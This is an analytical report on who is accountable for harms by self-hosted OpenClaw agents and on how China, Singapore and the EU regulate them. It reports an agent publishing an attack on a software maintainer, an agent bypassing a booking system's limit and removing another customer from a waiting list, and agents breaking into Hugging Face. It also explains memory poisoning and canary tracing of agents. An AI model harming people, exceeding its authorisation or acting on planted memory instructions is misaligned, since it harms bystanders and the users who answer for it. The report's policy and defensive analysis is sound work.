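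The operator said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication. Their statement contains the words "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

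The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to back down if it was right. It also contained the instruction "Don't be an asshole", but this evidently had little effect. Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak, a trick for getting a model past its safeguards.

The public record on GitHub is better evidence than the operator's word. Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack about eight hours in. Hardly anyone could keep that up by hand, so software almost certainly did the posting. But the operator could have sent the agent an instruction at any time, and GitHub's record wouldn't show it.

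Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are rough personal estimates by the target of the attack, though he gives the evidence for each possibility. Willison also thought an OpenClaw agent might do this on its own, but noted that someone could easily prompt one to do it.

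It is also unclear who wrote the most combative instructions. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to update the file, and the operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had been added or changed. A dated history of the file, stored where the agent couldn't edit it, would probably have shown who wrote them.

The virtual machine and separate accounts were sensible precautions that protected the operator's personal data. They did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent needed only the GitHub account and the blog that its operator had given it. The separate accounts also made the operator harder to find. If Marta's agent sends a cruel e-mail from her own address, the recipient knows whom to contact, but if she has given the agent its own address, as a careful operator might, the recipient may not know she is involved.

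### Who could have acted

In August 2026, an Australian asked an agent to book a gym class, and it found a way around the booking system's time limit. ASD (2026), an Australian government cyber security agency, says the agent also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. The user hadn't explicitly approved this. AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026) identifies the platform as OpenClaw and the model as Anthropic's Claude.

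| Case | Who could have prevented it? | Who could have stopped it? | Whom could the injured person contact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo's profile | Luo, with narrower instructions; the site, by asking him to confirm | Luo or the site | The site |
| Chong's photographs | Whoever set up the profile; X or the site, by checking the pictures | The same three | X and the site, neither of which had answered AFP |
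| The attack on Shambaugh | The operator, by reading posts before publication | The operator; GitHub, which hosted both the account and the blog | GitHub, or the agent itself; the operator was unknown for six days |
| The gym waiting list | The user, by approving changes first; the booking site, by enforcing its own rules | Probably nobody in time | The gym |

The operator had the most control over the matplotlib agent. Even if their version of events is entirely true, they had told the agent not to ask before responding, and they left it running for six days after the attack. When it told them about the angry reaction, they replied only that it should "act more professional". An operator can require approval for each post, take away an agent's accounts or switch it off, so the claim, posted from the matplotlib agent's account, that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent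 beyond adding a note to its prompt is wrong.

OpenClaw's developers have less control over any one agent than its operator does, because they can't switch off a copy on somebody else's machine, but they influence many more agents. In the default file they wrote, they invite agents to revise their own personalities. They could also require approval before an agent opens an account or publishes a post. David Krueger of the University of Montreal asked AFP whether an agent misbehaves because of poor design or because its user told it to. In the matplotlib case both may have contributed, and the operator is still responsible for their part even if the developers share the blame.

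None of the reports identifies a ClawHub skill as the cause. But sites can write skills too. Moltbook used its home page, which Willison reproduced, to tell people to send their agents a skill file with instructions for joining. A dating site that recruits agents this way could instruct them to show their owners the profile before publishing it. Since a model may not follow that instruction, the site should also withhold the profile until the owner confirms it.

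A company that hosts a model can refuse a request or close an account. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked through their own websites, but it's unclear which model wrote this one. A provider would also have had trouble recognising the harm from a single request, since an angry blog post about a software maintainer can be legitimate.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, imagines a job that passes through Claude, GPT-7 and fifteen copies of the open model Qwen. It argues that assessing human negligence requires first identifying the AI that acted and tying its actions to a person. This requirement seems too strict for the matplotlib case, where the same person set up the agent and chose all its models. Identifying that person matters much more than identifying which model wrote the post.

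### Labels and registers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that each agent have a unique identifier that others can verify. The agent would also carry expiring, non-transferable credentials showing who authorised it and for what. Other parties could then check whom they were dealing with, trace an action afterwards and intervene if something went wrong.

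Under the proposal, agent developers build the system that issues credentials, deployers manage the credentials, and cloud platforms tie them to a trusted environment so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. A self-hosted agent may lack the cloud platform's safeguard because it can run on a home computer. Its owner can also edit the software and remove the identifier. An agent that uses its owner's logged-in browser may then look like the owner to a website.

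A site could respond by admitting only agents with valid credentials. This might work well for banks or booking services, which have accounts to protect anyway. It would be harder for an open forum, where an agent without a credential could sign up as a person.

A visible label alone would have helped little in these cases. Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an agent, and a label on the "June Wu" profile wouldn't have told anyone that the pictures belonged to Chong. Both needed to reach a person who could remove the material.

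Moltbook asked owners to post a tweet to prove that an agent was theirs. The tweet links the agent to an X account, which may be fake. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, reports that a Moltbook breach exposed 1.5 million tokens that agents use to identify themselves. Someone with a stolen token could act as another person's agent, and investigators who trusted Moltbook's ownership records might then blame the wrong owner.

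Registering operators under their real names would make tracing more reliable but would seriously reduce their privacy. Ruan puts OpenClaw's monthly users at more than two million, most of whom have presumably harmed nobody. A leak could reveal the names of people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner. Operators who intend to cause harm would also be the least likely to register truthfully.

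Even a correct name can lead to harm if the wrong people get it. Shambaugh found clues to his attacker's location and background but didn't publish them because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. A register could reduce this risk by showing the public only a pseudonym and releasing the name through a legal process, though somebody would still have to keep the names secure.

A much easier measure would be to have every agent with its own account list a contact address that a person reads. The address needn't include the operator's name. Hostile operators would leave it out, but Marta would probably be happy to add one. Shambaugh could have written to the operator on the first day if that agent's profile had listed an address. OpenClaw could ask for one during setup.

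### Tracing an agent through its model

Shambaugh called the agent untraceable, but Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Owns This Agent?* that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people. Investigators can already trace individual incidents through platform records, payments and legal process, they write, but can't do so for a very large number of incidents.

The evidence is also split between the victim and the company that hosts the agent's model. The victim can see what the agent did but not which company hosts the model. The company has logs tied to an account but can't see what the agent does elsewhere. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that OpenAI was responsible.

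Chocron and colleagues connect the two kinds of evidence with a canary, a distinctive piece of text that the agent will read. To trace the matplotlib agent while it was still active, an authorised investigator could have answered one of its comments with a message containing an unusual reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. To respond, the agent would have sent the message to its model. The investigator would then have given the code and the approximate time to the likely model providers, which would have searched their logs for the code and found the account.

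Switching between providers wouldn't necessarily defeat this, since the investigator could ask several of them. A determined operator could still rewrite incoming text to remove strange codes, so the researchers also hide the signal in something the agent needs for its work, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing it makes the agent do its job badly. The researchers report near-perfect detection for simple codes when nobody tries to evade them, and say the subtler signals withstand deliberate rewriting.

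The method has a large privacy advantage because it doesn't require every operator to register. But model providers have to keep conversation logs for a time and search them when asked, and those logs can contain private mail. The researchers propose that providers accept requests only from authorised bodies, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, limit the number of requests and record each one. Victims would then need one of these bodies to take their case. It would often be enough for the provider to warn or suspend the operator without giving the victim a name.

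Tracing also requires the agent to keep reading new material, so it can't find an operator who has already switched the agent off. The matplotlib agent stayed active for days, long enough for an investigator to try. Neither tracing nor any other action by a model provider can stop an agent whose model runs entirely on the operator's own computer, as Shambaugh points out about the safeguards at the large AI companies. Chocron and colleagues reply that many of the most capable agents, including those of sophisticated attackers, still depend on hosted models. Tracing could therefore work in many serious cases, but not against operators willing to use a local model.

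### Limits set by the receiving site

A site can enforce limits regardless of the software or model an agent uses. The matplotlib rule worked in that sense, since it kept the agent's code out of the library. The agent then posted on its blog, where the maintainers had no authority. GitHub hosted the blog and could have acted, but an operator can also publish from a home server.

The gym's booking system could have rejected early bookings and stopped one customer from changing another's place in the queue. ASD recommends that online services check their software for vulnerabilities and properly authenticate users. These checks would also stop a dishonest human, and the gym wouldn't need to know whether a visitor is an agent.

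MoltMatch limited agents to four actions, but that did not protect Chong. The site also needed to check that the person in the photographs had agreed to the profile. A site could ask new users for a live picture and compare it with their photographs, but it would then hold sensitive data about every new user's face. It could instead hide a profile as soon as someone reports that the pictures are theirs, and ask for proof only if the profile's owner disputes the report. People could abuse this to hide genuine profiles for a while, much as they could with ClawHub's early reporting button. For a dating profile, a few days offline is usually a smaller harm than continuing to show someone's photographs without their consent.

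## Government responses in China, Singapore and the European Union

Governments have broader powers than a booking site or a dating service, but like OpenClaw's developers, they can't switch off all the agents, because no single company runs them. China restricted the software in state-controlled organisations, while some of its cities paid companies to build on it. Singapore published detailed but voluntary advice. The European Union already had a 2024 law that puts security duties on businesses that supply software and mostly exempts people who give it away.

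### China restricts its own offices

In early March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that the notices varied in strictness. Some banned certain employees from installing it even on personal phones that used the company's network, and one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Others required only prior approval. Several organisations had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal.

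Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. But Chinese authorities also warned about the software publicly. *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and that the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance. The official concern is therefore well documented, although the exact terms of the notices are not.

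Bloomberg linked the restrictions to OpenClaw's broad access to private data and its ability to communicate with the outside world. The Chinese leadership also treats data as a matter of national security. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) summarises the more technical reasons given by a centre under the Ministry of Public Security on 13 March. The centre warned that default settings left many gateways open to any internet address without authentication, that OpenClaw could store keys and chats unencrypted, and that agents might ignore their users and delete data. The warning about open gateways matches what researchers found that winter, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary installation with OpenClaw's current defaults.

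On 22 March, China's national computer emergency team and a cybersecurity association published guidance on using OpenClaw safely. They advised individuals to install it only on a dedicated device, in a virtual machine or in a container, and never to run it with administrator rights. They also advised users to keep private data out of it and install the latest releases (CGTN, 2026), and cloud companies to assess and strengthen the machines they rent out.

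This is sound advice, but an assistant without private data can't do much of what people want from it. The advice also competed with heavy promotion. The Star reported that government agencies in cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to start-ups building on OpenClaw. Tencent, Alibaba and others released versions that people could set up with one click. Shares in MiniMax, a model developer that launched an OpenClaw-based agent in late February, rose nearly 640 percent in the two months after its listing.

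The two policies are less contradictory than they look. A government can reasonably treat a start-up testing an agent differently from a state bank with millions of customers' records, because the start-up puts much less at risk. But one-click installation also attracts people with the least technical knowledge, who may not know what a virtual machine is.

### China's later rules on agents

On 31 March China's cybersecurity standards body, TC260, published a draft guide for "OpenClaw class" agents. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) reports that it covers these agents from installation to removal, including "shadow agents" that employees set up without approval. The guide applies to people and organisations that deploy open-source agents and excludes commercial systems. The consultation closed on 15 April, and Digital Policy Alert's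 *cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026) lists no final version.

A broader policy followed on 8 May, when three central bodies issued their Implementation Opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) includes a translation. The Opinions call for a clear division between decisions reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation and those an agent may make alone. The user keeps the final say over all of them. Under such a rule, Yue's agent would have needed her authorisation before deleting anything, though someone would still have had to build that limit into the software.

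The Opinions also divide agents by risk. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to permit and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, China will rely more on self-assessment and on rules set by platforms. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls this a top-down approach, in contrast to Singapore's. For now, the Opinions mostly direct officials and industry to develop rules and standards, so they impose few requirements on individual users. Recalls would have little effect on copies of OpenClaw already running on private machines.

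In June the market regulator published China's first national standard for connecting agents, which includes a single identity system for all of them. The standard has seven parts, covering matters such as identity codes and tool use (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). Companies that want their agents to work with other companies' services have a good reason to adopt it, but home users can leave the identity code out. From 29 July to 12 August, TC260 consulted on security requirements for interactions between agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026).

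China has had more immediate success with hosted services. Its rules on humanlike AI, which took effect on 15 July, require security assessments and algorithm registration, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom agents in their chatbots shortly before the rules took effect. Each company could do this for all its users at once.

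### Singapore explains the risks

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Case Study* (2026) on 14 May. The document gives voluntary advice on applying the country's general framework for agents, issued in January, to a single platform, OpenClaw. IMDA drew on the experience of government agencies and companies that had tried the software, including Microsoft and Tencent, which both have products based on it.

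IMDA identifies five main risks: immature code, weak access controls, exposure of private data, malicious skills, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in the agent's long-term memory. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, over ten of them critical.

In IMDA's example of memory poisoning, an attacker plants two instructions in an agent's memory. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the second is to copy any such collection to an external backup. Each looks reasonable by itself, but together they cause the agent to send the data to the attacker the next time it prepares a report. A person who checked each new memory separately could easily approve both.

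IMDA asks users to decide what the agent may do before they install it, and to prefer several narrow agents to one with access to everything. It advises against using the open-source version for critical business systems, or for individuals' financial transactions and sensitive personal data. It says a person should approve payments, important deletions and messages sent for an organisation. It also says organisations should train staff, watch for unusual behaviour and rebuild an agent's environment from a clean copy after an attack.

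IMDA wants users to test these limits too. They could ask the agent to "clean up the folder" and check that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting any files. They should also refuse approval and see what happens. The test takes a few minutes and would suit households as well as companies.

Much of the advice concerns protection that OpenClaw lacked or left switched off in May. The last column below covers whether Marta, the home user from earlier examples, could realistically add it.

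| Gap in OpenClaw | What IMDA wants users to add | Could Marta do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in a shared channel may instruct the agent | Limits on who can post, set in the chat service | Yes |
| The agent can open any file its user account can | A separate device or cloud machine, and an account with few rights | Yes, if she pays for the machine |
| A written instruction to ask first may fail | Approval enforced by software | Partly, by turning on OpenClaw's prompts for commands |
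| The agent can contact any site | A proxy the agent can't change, which checks outgoing requests | Probably not without help |
| The agent holds its own account keys | A vault that adds the keys to requests | More easily on NanoClaw, which includes one |
| Logs go to a folder that the computer clears on restart | A permanent folder for logs | Yes, by changing a setting |

IMDA adds that a basic container may not isolate an agent well enough without further measures, such as limits on network access. It also wants the off switch, the network rules and the logs kept where the agent can't change them. Pirch and colleagues recommend much the same protections, but they want designers to build them in, whereas IMDA asks users to supply them.

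Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) seems to have recognised that households can't do all this. Its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), published two weeks later, has a shorter list for individuals that leaves out the proxy and the vault. The agency asks them to use a device without sensitive data, install only trusted skills, require approval for serious actions and update promptly. It gives organisations the full set of measures and also tells them to check whether alternatives such as NanoClaw and NemoClaw meet their needs before relying on them.

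Singapore's IMDA wants people to accept the risks of broad access through "an intentional decision", not because they overlooked a default setting. The aim is fair, but people who overlook defaults are also unlikely to read a government case study. The advice will probably help companies most, since they have staff whose job is to read it.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act treats free software

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers network-connected software and devices supplied in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". A supplier can give software away and still be acting commercially, for example by charging more for support than it costs to provide, using the software to sell other services, or requiring users' personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability.

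The Act defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Manufacturers must assess the product's security risks, provide documentation and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. They must also check the free components they build in. If they find a flaw in one, they must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix they have written.

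Annex I of the Act also requires a secure default configuration. OpenClaw's usual settings let the agent run commands outside a sandbox without asking. A company that sold OpenClaw would have to justify those settings in its risk assessment or change them.

The Act treats an "open-source software steward" more lightly than a manufacturer. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to have a documented policy that encourages secure development and the effective handling of vulnerabilities. The steward must also cooperate with the authorities and report some attacks. Authorities can order a steward to correct a failure, but Article 64 exempts stewards from fines. A manufacturer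 that breaks its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Most of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026, and Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) explains that this duty covers products already on the market.

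A company that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its OpenClaw-based app must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The company must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do. The 24 hours start when the company becomes aware of the attack, but the EU's reporting platform doesn't yet record that moment, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide. The company therefore needs its own records to prove it reported on time.

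This duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw, so most of the advisories OpenClaw received early in the year would not have triggered it. But the Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, without the exclusions on OpenClaw's own list. A company might therefore have to report a successful prompt injection that OpenClaw's developers would not count as a vulnerability. This is an interpretation, since no article of the Act mentions prompt injection, but it follows fairly naturally from the definition.

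Much of the detail on free software comes from the Act's recitals, which explain the law and guide courts but create no duties by themselves. The European Commission published further guidance on 27 July, which is also not binding and contains 67 practical examples, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance to support implementation of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the Commission confirmed that free software is generally outside the Act unless someone markets it as part of a commercial activity, such as selling a paid enterprise edition.

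### What the AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act is a separate law that regulates AI systems mainly by how people use them. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, except in three situations.

The exemption doesn't cover systems supplied or put into use for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, or practices the Act bans, such as certain kinds of harmful manipulation. Finally, it doesn't cover systems subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. The provider of a system that deals directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that writes to strangers could well fall under this rule even though its code is free.

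The exemption covers OpenClaw's code but not the model it uses. The developer of a closed model such as Claude keeps its duties whether people use the model through the developer's website or a free platform. Developers of open models are exempt from some documentation requirements, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

### Four parties under the two laws

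The table gives the most likely position of four parties once all the duties apply.

| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act | Settled or interpretation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw Foundation | Steward | Exempt, apart from the three exceptions | The category exists in law; placing the Foundation in it is interpretation |
| Company selling a hosted version | Manufacturer if it also supplies an app; perhaps outside the Act if not | Provider of its own system, with duties that depend on its use | Selling is clearly commercial; the treatment of hosting is interpretation |
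| Volunteer who publishes a free skill | No duties | Almost certainly none | Largely settled if the skill earns nothing |
| Home user | No duties | No duties for personal use | Settled |

The OpenClaw Foundation fits the definition of a steward well because it is a non-profit that looks after free software that companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft build products on. Under the European Union's recitals, donations from manufacturers do not by themselves make a project commercial. However, the Foundation could become a manufacturer if it began selling support at a profit.

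OpenAI's role complicates this because it employs Steinberger, who still makes the final technical decisions. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission publishes draft guidance* reports that an earlier draft of the Commission's guidance assigned responsibility to whoever publishes and controls a project, and that permission to change the code did not by itself make someone responsible. The Foundation is the more natural candidate for responsibility because it publishes OpenClaw, but an authority could still ask who controls the project.

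The start date of a steward's reporting duty is also unclear. The reporting rules for manufacturers already apply, but the article that extends them to stewards has no early start date. On a literal reading, the Foundation does not have to report until December 2027. A recital gives September 2026 as the start date for reporting in general, so a cautious steward would report now.

The company selling a hosted version is the hardest case. If it sells a phone app that can't work without an agent on the company's servers, the Act probably covers both the app and the agent. If customers reach the agent only through WhatsApp or a web browser, there may be no product for the Act to cover, because it generally leaves cloud services to another EU law. That law applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers, so a small company renting out OpenClaw agents through WhatsApp might fall outside both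 laws, although its customers would face much the same risks as app users.

The company can't safely rely on OpenClaw's open-source licence for an exemption from the AI Act. It offers a system under its own name, perhaps with changes it hasn't published, and a recital excludes monetised AI components from the Act's open-source exceptions. If it marketed the agent for choosing job candidates, it would have to meet the high-risk requirements regardless of the licence.

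Volunteers are in a much simpler position, because someone who writes a free calendar skill and earns nothing from it isn't acting commercially. Hosting the skill doesn't in itself make ClawHub a distributor, since the European Union excludes the simple hosting of software on open repositories. But if the author used the skill to sell a paid calendar service, or filled it with links that earned a commission, they might count as a manufacturer. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a skill written entirely in ordinary prose is "computer code", which the Act's definition of software requires.

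Marta has no duties under either law as long as she runs her agent for herself and her family, however much she changes the code. If she substantially modified OpenClaw and sold the result, she would become a manufacturer. If she used the agent to run a business, she would lose the AI Act's exclusion for personal use.

Neither law gives the victim of an agent a simple way to get compensation. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for damage from unsafe products, including damage caused by missing security updates. But it excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity and does not cover harm to reputation, so it would have been little help to Shambaugh.

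### What each approach can enforce

| | China | Singapore | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | State bodies, state-owned enterprises and banks; hosted services under separate rules | Nobody | Commercial suppliers, and stewards more lightly |
| What authorities can do | Inspect office devices and remove the software | Advise and warn | Fine manufacturers and take unsafe products off the market |
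| Cost to small developers | Little so far, and subsidies for some | None | None if they earn nothing; considerable if they sell |
| Cost to users | State employees lose a tool or need permission | Time, and perhaps a second machine | Possibly higher prices or fewer products |

China's restrictions are the easiest to enforce because the state controls the organisations and their computers. They work quickly and do not require anyone to find a flaw in the software first. Any employer in any country could do the same. But a ban covering office devices does not apply to an employee's laptop at home, for which Cui describes only recommendations.

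The EU can impose much larger penalties, but mainly on companies with customers or assets in Europe. Its law regulates the product itself, so users get safer defaults without having to read anything. TC260's draft takes nearly the opposite approach. It covers people who deploy open-source agents and leaves out commercial services, which China regulates under other rules. The EU has no security guidance for OpenClaw's home users comparable to Singapore's, and its new law requires little of the people who distribute the free version.

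None of the three would have quickly stopped the operator of the matplotlib agent, who was anonymous and apparently sold nothing.

### Duties for volunteers or for companies

When the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, several open-source organisations warned of a "chilling effect", according to Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A volunteer who publishes a program in their spare time can't promise five years of support, write formal risk assessments or answer an authority within 24 hours. If failing to do so could lead to a fine, the sensible choice would be to stop publishing. Users would then lose the program and its security fixes, and companies that relied on it would have to maintain an abandoned copy.

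Legal deadlines would probably have driven away some of OpenClaw's already overloaded maintainers and left fewer people to repair the same flaws.

The EU largely accepted this argument and put the main duties on commercial suppliers. A company that earns money from free software can hire people to secure it and spread the cost over its customers. If compliance cost a hypothetical €60,000 a year, a company with 20,000 subscribers could cover it by charging each one €3, while a volunteer would have to pay the full amount. Because commercial suppliers must share their fixes, some of the money they spend on their own products should also improve the free software.

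This settles convincingly who should pay, but it has weaknesses. A start-up with 200 subscribers would need €300 from each, and the Act gives the smallest companies only limited relief, such as not fining them for missing the 24-hour deadline. Some companies might avoid Europe. Others might stop selling a finished product and instead help customers install the free version, which would leave those customers with OpenClaw's own defaults. Shared fixes also need volunteers to review them.

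The largest gap affects users like Marta. She uses the free version, so no manufacturer owes her a secure default, and its steward needs only a policy that encourages secure development. The European Commission can narrow this gap without putting duties on volunteers by setting up voluntary programmes to certify the security of free software. Users, companies or public authorities can pay for the assessment. For example, NVIDIA or a government could pay to have a version of OpenClaw assessed with its sandbox already on, and Marta could install that version instead.
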